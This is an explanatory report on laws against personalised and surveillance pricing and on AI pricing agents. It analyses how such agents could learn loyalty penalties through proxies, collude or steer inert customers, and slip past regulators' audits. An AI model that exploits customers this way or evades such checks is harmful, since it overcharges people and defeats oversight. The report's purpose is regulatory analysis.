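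In June 2026 the state's legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban using personal data to tailor prices to individuals. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains that loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as veterans would stay legal if they were open to everyone who met clearly disclosed conditions. The act would exempt companies regulated under insurance law. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November 2026, and Smalley reports that campaigners feared she might weaken its wording even if she signed it.

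Seattle became the first American city to ban surveillance pricing when its law was signed in October 2026. New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5. The bill covers shops as well as websites and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It applies to personal data including purchasing history, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Genuine discounts and loyalty programmes remain legal. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, and the bill was awaiting his signature on 17 November, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026).

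California's AB 446 originally would have banned firms from using personal information to set prices. In 2025 legislators narrowed it to grocery shops that use such information to raise prices, and its sponsor postponed it to 2026. California was still considering a ban in August 2026, according to FOX 9's *What is personalized pricing?* (2026). Smalley's November list of states with bans includes New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, but not California. The New Jersey entry is doubtful because FOX 9 describes that state's measure as a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels.

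At national level, the FTC says it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but it can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

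*Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in draft on 19 August, applies these tests to cases where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. Under the draft, firms should tell these customers that the price is personal, what it is based on and what types of data were used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. Comments were due by 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The statement would not bind the courts or create new duties, so in each case the FTC would still have to prove a breach of existing law.

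### Would the laws reach a loyalty penalty?

A firm may be able to avoid the bans by presenting a loyalty penalty as a discount for newcomers. Suppose a fitness app charges new customers $10 a month and everyone who has stayed more than a year $15. If the standard price is $10 and an algorithm uses purchase histories to pick out the people who will pay $15, New York City's ban would probably apply. But if the standard price is $15 and the app advertises $5 off for new customers, the exception for discounts would probably protect it, even though customers pay the same amounts.

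| Measure | Unadvertised higher price for long tenure | Advertised discount for new customers |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure rule | Legal, but may need a notice | Legal |
| One Fair Price Act (New York State) | Probably illegal, except in insurance | Probably legal |
| New York City ban | Probably illegal | Probably legal |
| Seattle ban | Depends on whether personal data include tenure | Depends on the exceptions for discounts |
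| California's AB 446, as narrowed in 2025 | Illegal only in grocery shops | Probably legal |
| FTC draft statement | Firm should disclose it where customers expect one price | Probably legal if the advertisement is accurate |

Courts have not yet settled these questions. A firm might argue, for example, that a price rise after one year is not personalised if it applies to everybody. The city bill as introduced also exempted price differences tied to the cost of serving a customer, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. A firm that relied on this exemption would have to show that its costs justified the difference, as an insurer does when it charges riskier customers more.

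Britain's ceiling on insurance renewal prices takes account of cash incentives for new customers, so an insurer gains nothing by calling the difference between its new-customer and renewal prices a discount. The American bans arose from concern about privacy and were not designed to equalise prices for new and existing customers. Their exceptions protect the offers that shoppers like.

The FTC's test has a different weakness, because it depends on what customers expect. In the FCA's survey, about 90% of people already thought that new insurance customers paid less. If people expect a loyalty penalty, a firm could argue that charging one misleads nobody. The FTC could reply that customers are still misled about the reason for the higher price, because they expect insurers to base prices on their risk, not their reluctance to switch. The draft supports this reply, since it says misleading customers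 about the basis for a price can also break the law.

In one of the draft's examples, a ride-hailing company charges someone more because they have no rival apps on their phone. This is close to a loyalty penalty, because the missing apps are a proxy for not shopping around. The draft also suggests that a firm could base a price on a customer's previous purchases if it fully explained this. The FTC has not decided whether some personalised prices would be unfair even with full disclosure.

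### The case against bans and the case for them

Businesses mainly argue that customers will lose discounts under the bans. In *Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing* (2026), the Partnership for New York City predicted that the city's bill would eliminate personalised discounts and loyalty rewards. The trade group NetChoice called the bill's definitions too broad and its exceptions inconsistent, and warned that a supermarket chain might offer rewards outside the city that it could not offer inside. The exceptions partly answer the objection about discounts, but a coupon that a shop sends to one person because of their purchase history may not qualify, even if it saves them money.

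Economists add that personal prices can help people who would otherwise go without. Suppose four people would pay at most $10, $9, $5 and $4 for an app that costs almost nothing to supply. With a single price, the firm earns most by charging $9. Two people buy the app, and only the one who would have paid $10 gains, by $1. If the firm can tell which two people would pay more, it charges them $9 and the other two $4. All four now buy the app, and the person who would have paid $5 also gains $1, which doubles the customers' combined gain to $2.

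But with perfect information, the firm would charge each person their maximum. All four would still buy the app, but none would gain anything, and the firm's revenue would have risen from $18 to $28. According to the research that the FTC cites in its draft, personalised pricing probably raises profits and helps some customers at the expense of others, and customers are less likely to benefit as it becomes more sophisticated. Competition can limit customers' losses, but it protects loyal customers less because they rarely look at rivals' prices.

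Campaigners think firms are already close to the harmful end of this range. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told New York City's council that companies could now set each price at the most a person would pay. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said the city's ban would spare eight million people from wondering whether their search history affects what they pay. Gedye also expects some firms to change their pricing nationwide rather than run a separate system for one city. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls on the FTC to both require disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data.

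There is still little public evidence that firms personalise prices. The retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace that the practice was not widespread among mainstream retailers, but that AI was making it easier and shoppers would find it very difficult to detect. A lack of complaints is therefore not reassuring. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) argues for more restraint from the FTC. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because the firms hold most of it.

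A disclosure rule could leave customers worse off if some firms stop personalising prices to avoid embarrassment while others carry on. The FTC's draft cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when only some firms in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. A ban on every seller would avoid this if firms obeyed it, but regulators would need a way to find those that did not.

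## AI pricing agents: what experiments show and how a penalty could be learned

A firm that lets a pricing agent work out prices from how customers respond could break a ban on personalised prices without anyone at the firm deciding to. Some pricing agents learn from sales by trial and error. Others are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which read about past sales and name a price or negotiate one.

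### How pricing agents work

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes pricing as a learning problem in which the seller chooses prices with the goal of profit. The seller does not know how many people will buy at each price, so it has to experiment. The simplest learning systems are called bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A bandit tries several prices, keeps an average of the profit each one earns, and gradually uses the best one more often. Rothschild suggested bandits for pricing in 1974, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

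Reinforcement learning also accounts for how today's price affects later profit. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent estimates the present and future profit from each price in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every result. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers that stop experimenting can get stuck at a high price, because once they charge only that price, their estimates for the other prices stop changing.

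Researchers have adapted these methods to insurance. In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* (2023), the agent receives a new customer's features, quotes a premium and observes only whether the customer accepts. Its reward for a sale is the customer's lifetime value, the measure some British insurers used to justify selling the first policy at a loss.

A firm directs a language model through written instructions, called a prompt, because the model has no built-in profit formula. Software supplies the model with sales records and applies the prices it sets. The model may also write notes to read next time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level.

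Language models can also haggle, with mixed results so far. In *PrefBench* (2026), models selling to simulated buyers with hidden preferences tended to settle immediately and earned much less than a simple rule that conceded gradually. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), sellers did best by opening far above cost and lowering the price over several rounds, so buyers paid different prices depending on how hard they resisted. British insurance and broadband customers who haggle already pay less than those who don't, and an agent using this strategy could extend that gap to every sale.

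Customers who use their own AI assistants may not escape this. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) argues that a buyer's agent can reveal how much its user would pay by acting faithfully on the user's character and tastes, so the seller doesn't need the user's browsing history.

### Where firms use them

The Bank of England asked over 1,600 British firms about their pricing between November 2025 and January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel (2026), in *This time it's personal*, report that 21% used algorithms, including AI, to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and that this share was set to reach 31% within a year. Personalised pricing was common in every sector but mostly took simple forms, such as discounts for loyalty card holders. Lombardelli and Patel suggest that fear for their reputation may hold British firms back more than the technology does.

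Firms rarely disclose that they use AI to set prices, so Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, measured adoption from job advertisements. They found that larger and more productive American firms were more likely to adopt it. One of Amazon's businesses has deployed a pricing model that learns from customers' choices, according to *Choice Modeling and Pricing for Scheduled Services* (2025). In a trial, the business sent 25% of its automated quote requests to the model and retrained it daily on the last few weeks of data.

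Many systems still leave the decision to a person. Delta, one of the airlines in the FTC's new inquiry, says it is testing AI recommendations from the company Fetcherr to assist its pricing analysts, and that it does not share personal information with Fetcherr. Software vendors also offer designs for "merchant agents" that can prepare price changes for a person to approve. Little public evidence shows how many firms let an agent set prices without approval. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, a review by Bank of England staff (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026), adds that it is unclear how finely firms target customers with pricing technology.

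### When language models compete on price

Most experiments with pricing agents concern competition between sellers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms sell the same product and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Either firm can take the whole market by undercutting the other, so competition should push the price down almost to cost.

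The researchers tested seven ordinary learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, with ten runs of ten million periods each. Prices ended close to cost in 25 of the pairings.

They then tested language models in two main set-ups. In one, the model saw a full record of past periods, including its rival's prices, and named one price each period. In the other, it saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, updated a plan that gave each possible price a probability. Software then drew prices at random according to those probabilities.

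When the model played against a copy of itself, prices stayed high in the first set-up and fell close to cost in the second. The second set-up was still profitable against slower rivals. Over 2,000 periods against four of the ordinary algorithms, the model took 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt such an agent even if the agent did not raise prices.

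To find out why results differed between the set-ups, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a similar market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, although results varied widely between the five runs of each variant. The researchers conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm deploys an agent, as well as the agent's prompt and underlying model, because deployment also affects its prices.

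This market has no loyal customers, because everyone compares both prices every time. Each firm also charges everyone the same, so a high price is not a loyalty penalty. Evidence from real markets on whether algorithms raise prices is mixed. Savagar and colleagues cite one study in which algorithms increased petrol retailers' margins by 15%, and another in which drug retailers charged less when their algorithms reacted quickly to rivals.

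The warning about audits does carry over. An important choice in designing an agent that sets renewal prices would be whether it sees each customer's past responses or only totals for all customers. With totals alone, it could not identify the customers who had accepted earlier increases.

A written instruction not to exploit loyal customers might help only partly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested a similar remedy, changing the prompt, against high prices in a market with two language-model sellers. The change brought prices closer to the competitive level, but they generally stayed above it.

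### A price for each customer

An agent can impose a loyalty penalty only if it can charge customers different prices. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called Bazaar. In each round, a language model offers a product and a price to each of 24 simulated customers. The product has three features with five levels each, which makes 125 versions. Three rival sellers that follow fixed rules also make offers, and each customer takes the offer that gives the most value for the price.

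The model is never shown what customers value. After each sale, it receives the winning seller, product and price, and writes a note about that customer for the next round. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers change their preferences without warning. Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, mostly in ten runs of about 79 rounds. They also tested bandit algorithms.

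| Seller | Total profit | Share of sales won | Profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling (a bandit) | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

Gemini made more sales than Claude but earned less, because it charged too little. Across the models, total profit correlated more strongly with profit per sale (0.99) than with the share of sales won (0.88). The most successful agents were therefore the ones that best judged how much each customer would pay. Even the best earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made, so a better agent could charge customers considerably more.

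The agents did this without personal data. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately gave the customers no ages, incomes or other traits, so each agent had only a label for each customer and a record of past offers. If a firm removed sensitive traits from its agent's inputs, the agent would still have enough information to set individual prices.

Each rival seller starts at $3 above cost. It raises a customer's price by $0.50 to $1.50 after every sale to them and lowers it by $0.25 to $0.75 after every lost sale. Someone who always bought from the same seller would see the price rise by about $1 a round, which is price walking, although the rule does not mention loyalty. On average, a customer's price would stop rising only if they rejected two out of every three offers.

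Bazaar's customers compare all four offers in every round, so no customer is inert and competition from rivals limits these increases. The main results are averages across customers, so they do not show whether the language models charged more to customers who were less likely to leave.

### Why the prices alone are not enough

In an enforced cartel, each firm keeps its prices high because the others would punish undercutting with price cuts of their own. Pricing agents can also charge high prices without that threat, which may call for a different remedy. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether pricing agents would carry out the punishment.

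Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to favour choices that led to higher profit. They trained one version against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that cheated by undercutting. They then paired each version with a copy of itself. In both pairs, profits were 96% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level.

To tell the pairs apart, Tran and Yu duplicated each running market and forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10% for one period. Both markets used the same random draws, so any later difference came from the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period.

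The agents that had trained against the copying rival did not react to the price cut, so cheating was profitable. Those that had trained against the cheater matched the cut in full, which removed the gain from cheating. This second result held in only four of nine training runs, so the same training method does not reliably produce the same agent. What agents wrote also did not reliably predict what they did. Most of the untrained models that wrote about price wars while following a prompt never started one.

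A firm can charge its loyal customers more without colluding with other firms, so the findings about punishment do not apply to loyalty penalties. The method still applies, because a regulator could copy a pricing agent and change one customer's record instead of changing one seller's price as Tran and Yu did.

Tran and Yu also found that agents learned only from actions they readily tried. No language model learned to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater unless the researchers forced it into the training. Similarly, an agent that never tries a high price on inert customers cannot learn that they would pay it.

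### No direct test on loyal customers yet

No published experiment appears to have shown a pricing agent charging loyal or inert customers more than others. A few have come close.

*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) reports a contest between pricing algorithms in a simulated market. As the share of loyal customers rose from none to all, each seller went from facing fierce competition to being practically a monopolist. Five algorithms charged more as that share rose, while three did not. The reported prices are averages for whole markets, so they do not show that loyal customers paid more than others in the same market.

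In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated 200 customers hiring cars from six language-model sellers, and gave only half the customers an AI assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. Assisted customers would have saved $13.70 a day if sellers had not reacted, but the sellers raised their daily rates and cut their fees, which reduced the saving to $8.70.

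The worry was that people without assistants would pay for this. A forecast based on simpler simulated customers and sellers put their extra cost at $3.60 a day, but across 30 simulated markets it was $0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30. Sellers could not see who had an assistant, so they could not single out the others, which makes the experiment closer to a test of the waterbed effect than of a loyalty penalty. The simulated customers also read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking finds that 1% of real shoppers or fewer do.

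### How an agent could learn the penalty

Suppose an insurer lets a bandit algorithm set its renewal prices. Every policy costs £100 to provide, and the agent can charge £110, £130 or £150. Half of the customers are active and compare prices before renewing, and the other half are inert. The agent has no data on this or on how long anyone has been with the insurer, but it does have data on how often people log in to their accounts. In this example, active customers log in often and inert ones rarely.

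The expected profit on a customer is their chance of renewing multiplied by the price minus £100:

| Price | Active: chance of renewing | Active: expected profit | Inert: chance of renewing | Inert: expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £110 | 0.80 | £8.00 | 0.95 | £9.50 |
| £130 | 0.20 | £6.00 | 0.92 | £27.60 |
| £150 | 0.05 | £2.50 | 0.88 | £44.00 |

The agent tries all three prices on both groups and keeps an average of the profits. It ends up charging £110 to people who log in often and £150 to people who rarely do. Nobody told it to penalise loyalty, and tenure is not an input, but log-in frequency has become a proxy for willingness to switch.

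The agent would learn the higher price for inert customers faster than the lower price for active ones. It would need about five inert customers at each price for the difference in profit between £130 and £150 to exceed two standard errors. For active customers, it would need about 160 at each price to tell £110 from £130.

Inert customers are also more likely to stay. If the two groups start out equal in size, inert customers make up about 72% of those who remain after ten renewals. Most long-standing customers would then pay £40 more than active customers who cost the same to insure.

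The probabilities are invented, but the inert group is plausible. In the Central Bank of Ireland's data, 87% of customers who had stayed nine years or more renewed, although they paid well above cost on average.

In this example, hiding log-in data from the agent would raise the price for active customers and leave the price for inert ones unchanged. If the agent could not see log-ins and had to charge everyone the same, its expected profit per customer would be £8.75 at £110, £16.80 at £130 and £23.25 at £150. It would therefore charge everyone £150 and lose nearly all of the active customers.

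With a poor proxy, the agent would charge more people the high price. It earns most by charging £150 in any group where more than about 18% of people are inert, and by charging £110 only where fewer than about 10% are. Active customers who rarely log in would therefore pay £150 too, unless they left.

### What lifetime value and complaints would change

The bandit in this example considers only one renewal at a time. An agent that counted lifetime value would also consider the later profit it loses when a customer leaves. If a customer faces the same price and the same chance of renewing, r, every year, the expected number of renewals is r ÷ (1 − r). Multiplying this by the yearly profit gives the lifetime value, here without discounting later years:

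| Price | Active: lifetime value | Inert: lifetime value |
|---|---|---|
| £110 | £40.00 | £190 |
| £130 | £7.50 | £345 |
| £150 | £2.63 | £367 |

The agent would still charge active customers £110 and inert customers £150. But for inert customers, the advantage of £150 over £130 shrinks from 59% to 6%. If their chance of renewing at £150 were 0.87 instead of 0.88, the lifetime value at that price would fall to £335, and the agent would choose £130. Counting lifetime value can therefore reduce the penalty, in this case from £40 to £20.

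*Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) found similar evidence in a real car insurance portfolio. It calculated the most profitable offers over three consecutive renewals, allowing for the customers that a high price drives away later. The results still suggested that raising renewal prices would substantially increase the insurer's profits.

A pricing agent may have more reason to keep prices down if customers who feel badly treated buy less later. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) builds a theoretical model on the assumption that an offer above what the buyer considers acceptable makes later sales less likely, even if the buyer rejects it. The seller's agent then keeps its prices down if it expects enough future business from that buyer. Xie cites a field experiment with people who had recently paid a higher price for an item.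 Those who were then shown deeper discounts on it placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. But this effect depends on customers seeing the lower price, and inert customers are the least likely to look for it.

Penalising the agent for complaints has a similar weakness. Suppose 2% of inert customers complain if they are charged £150 and none do at £130. With the original one-year objective, the agent would choose £130 only if the penalty exceeded £820 per complaint. If it knew who had complained before, it could avoid most of the penalty by cutting the price only for those customers, a result Maryland's regulator warned of when it banned price optimisation.

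## Would the regulators' tests catch a pricing agent?

In the insurance example, the agent learned to charge £110 to active customers and £150 to inert ones, although every policy costs £100 to provide. Whether a regulator would notice depends largely on when the agent can tell the two groups apart.

A pricing agent may be able to identify inert customers at the first quote, from signs such as where they shop and which browser they use. *When Agents Shop for You* cites a 2020 finding by Shiller that browsing histories alone are a very effective guide to the most a person will pay. An agent with such data would charge inert customers £150 from the start. An agent that relies on log-ins has to wait until people have bought a policy, so it would quote every new customer £110 and then raise the price for inert ones at their first renewal.

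The table gives the result of each test, assuming that the two groups are equal in number at the first renewal.

| Test | Agent recognises inert customers at first quote | Agent recognises them only after purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Margin by tenure | Average rises from 21.2% at first renewal to 24.0% at the sixth | Average jumps from 9.1% for new customers to 21.2% at first renewal |
| Equivalent new business price | No gap | £40 gap or none, depending on the comparison quote |
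| Review of the model's inputs | Tenure is not an input, but prices differ by £40 for the same cost | Tenure is not an input, but prices differ by £40 for the same cost |
| Published tariffs | No individual prices to compare | At most, the £110 price for newcomers |
| Matched shoppers with new accounts | £40 gap if some shoppers look inert | No gap |
| Manager's attestation | Manager can truthfully sign | Depends on the comparison quote |

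### When new and renewing prices match

To apply the British ceiling, an insurer needs to know what each renewing customer would pay as a new one. If the agent recognises inert customers at once, the new-customer price is £150 for an inert customer and £110 for an active one. These are the same prices they pay to renew, so the insurer passes.

Comparing margins by tenure takes more data, because it requires the price, expected cost and tenure of every policy. Inert customers are offered £150 at renewal and active customers £110. The two groups are the same size at the first renewal, so the average offer is £130. Each year 88% of inert customers and 80% of active customers renew, so the ratio of inert to active customers grows by a tenth (0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1). By the sixth renewal there are 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, inert customers for every active one, and the average offer has risen to about £134.70,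 although nobody's price has changed.

The average margin rises by only 2.8 percentage points over those five years, which an auditor could easily dismiss. In the FCA's market study, home insurance margins were 19 points higher for customers who had stayed five full years than for those who had stayed one. British supervisors have also accepted rises that occur because careful shoppers leave sooner, as this one does. If the auditor's regression included the feature the agent uses, the tenure coefficient would fall to zero.

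The FCA's answers to firms' questions about the ban, last updated in September 2024, give it some grounds to object. Firms must make sure their pricing does not "indirectly or inadvertently discriminate", for instance through factors that correlate closely with tenure. This could cover a penalty that an agent learned without anyone intending it. But the FCA accepts that average margins can rise as the mix of customers changes. In such cases, it expects that some long-standing customers could have below-average margins. That is true here, because loyal active customers still pay £110.

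The insurer might also say that inert customers cost more to serve. Chan and colleagues point out that customers who phone cost more than those who use online services, and that customers who phone tend to belong to groups, such as the elderly, that price walking may have hit hardest. If customers who rarely log in call instead, at a cost of £8 a year per customer, that would justify £8 of the £40 difference. An auditor would need data on these costs to check the claim, because the FCA's margin leaves them out.

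Comparing new customers with each other reveals more about this kind of agent. Two new customers with the same expected cost of £100 pay £110 and £150. The FCA says firms may use their commercial judgement in setting margins for new customers, even if they charge less to people they expect to leave soon. But the amount a customer pays above the cost of the risk must bear a reasonable relationship to the firm's other costs or to the quality of the cover and service. An insurer would struggle to explain why one customer pays £50 above cost and another £10 for the same policy. The American state bans on price optimisation would also apply, because they cover new customers.

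Whether this agent charges a loyalty penalty is debatable. Each customer pays what a similar newcomer pays, so strictly speaking the extra £40 is a charge for being unlikely to switch. But it falls mostly on loyal customers, and more so with each renewal.

### What counts as a new customer

Now suppose the agent identifies inert customers only by their log-ins. Dan bought his policy for £110 and has logged in once all year, so the agent offers to renew it for £150. To check this against the British ceiling, the insurer asks the agent what it would charge Dan as a new customer. If the insurer leaves out his log-ins, the agent quotes £110, so the penalty is £40 and the renewal price breaks the rule. If it includes them, the agent quotes £150 and the measured penalty is zero.

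The British rules do not expressly settle which quote is right. Insurers must use what they have learned about a customer's risk, but the FCA lets them decide what to assume when they lack behavioural information about a renewing customer. Dan's case is the reverse, because the insurer has behavioural information about him that it could not have about a new customer.

A second rule would probably catch the agent anyway. Under this rule, the "new customer" prices that an insurer calculates for long-standing customers should not systematically exceed the prices that real new customers pay. If the insurer leaves log-ins in the calculation, these prices average £130 at the first renewal, while every real new customer pays £110. An auditor could also find the same difference by comparing margins by tenure, without needing to know what information the agent used.

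To close the gap in the first rule, a regulator could define a new customer by what the firm would know at a first quote:

ceiling = expected cost, from everything known about the risk + margin, from first-quote information only

If Dan's driving data reduced his expected cost to £90, his ceiling would be £100, because the agent adds £10 for every newcomer. His log-ins could change the ceiling only if they helped predict his claims. An insurer might well find such a link. The FCA accepts, for example, that fraud is generally less likely among customers who have stayed longer. The auditor would therefore also have to check the size of the effect. If people who rarely log in cost £2 more in claims, that justifies £2 of the £40.

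The Irish rule would allow Dan's increase because it does not limit the first renewal price. If the agent took two years to recognise him, the increase would come at his second renewal, and the Central Bank of Ireland would face the same question about which information belongs in the comparison quote.

If an agent can tell at the first quote which customers are unlikely to switch, this definition does not cover it, because the agent uses only information available at that quote. Only a rule about how firms treat new customers, such as the FCA's fair value rule or the American bans, can cover such an agent.

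### Inputs, tariffs, shoppers and signatures

A regulator reviewing the model as American states do would need a list of its inputs and the price each customer would pay if it were based only on cost. The list would include log-in frequency, but not tenure or any estimate of how likely someone is to switch, so the reviewer would have to ask why log-ins affect the price. Comparing prices with costs, as Maryland did with Allstate, would be more reliable. If the agent is a language model, one of its inputs may be a whole conversation, in which customers can reveal that they have not looked at other insurers.

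Statistical tests can also look for proxies. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) tested whether quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois used proxies for race. Their method fits one regression of price on permitted factors and a second that also includes race. If the coefficient on a permitted factor changes, that factor was acting as a proxy for race. The usual formula for the uncertainty of this change treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and it flagged none of the insurers. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16. The data describe postcodes, not individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method.

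The agent in the example would pass this test if an auditor replaced race with tenure. Log-in frequency fully determines the renewal price, so adding tenure to the regression changes nothing. The agent exploits customers' unwillingness to switch, which insurers do not record directly.

Published tariffs worked in energy because suppliers sold the same few deals to everyone. An agent that quotes each person a price has no list of deals to publish. The insurer could publish a standard price of £150 and let the agent take £40 off for active customers. That price would be accurate, but the penalty would look like a discount. If the agent charges every newcomer £110, outsiders can find that price by asking for a quote, but they cannot see the £150 in renewal letters. A rule like Ofgem's, which opens newcomers' deals to existing customers, would give Dan the right to pay £110 if he asked.

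Matched shoppers would find the £40 gap only if the agent recognised inert customers at the first quote and some of the shoppers looked inert. Volunteers for a price-comparison study are more likely to look active. If the agent relies on log-ins after purchase, new accounts will all get £110. To find the gap, researchers would then have to buy policies, ignore half of them for a year and wait for the renewal offers.

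A manager's attestation covers only what the firm has checked. If the agent charges customers who are unlikely to switch £150 from the start, a manager could truthfully confirm that renewing customers pay no more than equivalent new ones. The FCA no longer requires the yearly attestation, though senior managers are still accountable under its general rules. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA, found no reason to replace those rules. But responsibility will be harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

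The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a firm is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The CMA advises firms to test agents before using them, monitor the results and have someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges with customers. The paper's examples cover marketing, refunds, customer questions and deal comparison, but not individual prices. Someone reading renewal conversations one at a time would probably see nothing wrong with an offer of £150, because the problem appears only when that offer is compared with the £110 offered to another customer who costs the firm the same to serve.

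### Haggling, steering and models that keep changing

The British ceiling applies when the insurer prepares the renewal notice. After that, the insurer can agree a lower price with anyone who haggles. An agent could therefore send everyone a notice at the highest permitted price and bargain with those who object. If it offers everyone £150 and then drops to £110 for those who haggle, the notices are identical and the £40 gap arises only in the conversations.

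The ceiling on renewal prices must take account of discounts that newcomers negotiate, but the FCA leaves the method to the firm. If half of all newcomers haggle £150 down to £110, the insurer could argue for a ceiling of £130, the average, while a stricter reading would cap every renewal at £110. The FCA also says firms should not deal with long-standing customers in ways that make them more likely than others to accept the renewal price. This rule covers effects as well as intentions, so it can apply to an agent that nobody told to exploit customers. To enforce it, the FCA would need the opening offer, the final price and the customer's tenure for each conversation.

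A high rate of accepted offers would not show whether the prices were fair. Even the low-earning language models in *PrefBench* closed more than 99% of their deals. A more skilled seller could also learn from the customer's first reply. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* found that buyers who conceded quickly revealed how much they would pay, so the seller did not need to bargain to find out. A customer who accepts the first renewal offer gives the agent similar information for next year.

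The agent can also steer inert customers to a more profitable product. Suppose it offers active customers a basic policy for £110 and inert customers a "plus" policy for £150, and these cost the insurer £100 and £105 to provide. Everyone who asks for the same policy gets the same price, so a test that compares prices for each policy finds no penalty. But the insurer earns a 9% margin on active customers and 30% on inert ones. An audit that compares margins across products could catch this.

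In the Bazaar experiment, the language models chose both the product and the price for each customer. Ahmed and colleagues argue that customers paid different prices because they received different products, not because of who they were, and that customers could still accept a rival's offer. The second point is weaker for inert customers, who rarely look at rival offers. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, warns that AI agents may steer people to more profitable products that suit them less, and that closer personalisation could make the steering harder for them to notice.

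Concessions raise a similar problem, since an agent could keep the price the same and give active customers something extra. Firms asked the FCA how to value a free MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars, that cost the insurer £30 but was worth £60 to the customer. The FCA did not choose between the two values. It told firms to consider whether using their own cost would systematically discriminate by tenure. If an agent gives free MOTs only to active customers, the penalty for other customers is £30 or £60, depending on which value is used.

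Frequent updates make yearly checks less useful. Suppose an agent charges inert customers the extra £40 for four weeks, until its next update happens to remove it. Averaged over the year's renewals, the penalty is about £3 (£40 × 4 ÷ 52), but people who renew in those four weeks pay the full £40. The FCA expects firms to have procedures for staying compliant after material changes to their pricing models, and to tell it about changes that carry a material risk of harm. It is unclear whether every automatic update would count. Mills also warns that prices will be less comparable as firms tailor them more closely to individuals, and that it may be hard to tell harmless personalisation from charging people more for nothing extra.

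### How many quotes an audit needs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one quote from each of two customers proves little. The number of quotes an auditor needs depends on how much prices vary and how small a gap matters:

quotes per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The standard deviation measures how widely prices vary within each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

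If prices have a standard deviation of £40 and the auditor wants to detect a £5 gap, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 64, or about 1,000 quotes per group. For a £40 gap, 16 quotes per group are enough. Detecting the rise in the average offer from £130 to £134.70 would take more than 1,100 quotes at each of the two renewals.

A large insurer's records easily provide that many quotes, but outsiders would struggle to collect them. The Instacart study had 193 usable submissions in total. Outside researchers would need at least 32 policies to find Dan's £40 penalty. Those policies would cost £3,520 at £110 each, and each would need a real car or home.

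The formula assumes that prices vary at random around an average. Many pricing algorithms always return the same price for the same inputs, so an auditor's regression mispredicts some prices only because it is simpler than the algorithm. Huang and Hooker show that the usual estimates of uncertainty are invalid in this case. In the Illinois data, the usual and corrected estimates differed by a factor of up to 2.6, and either could be the larger. Standard statistical software can calculate the corrected version.

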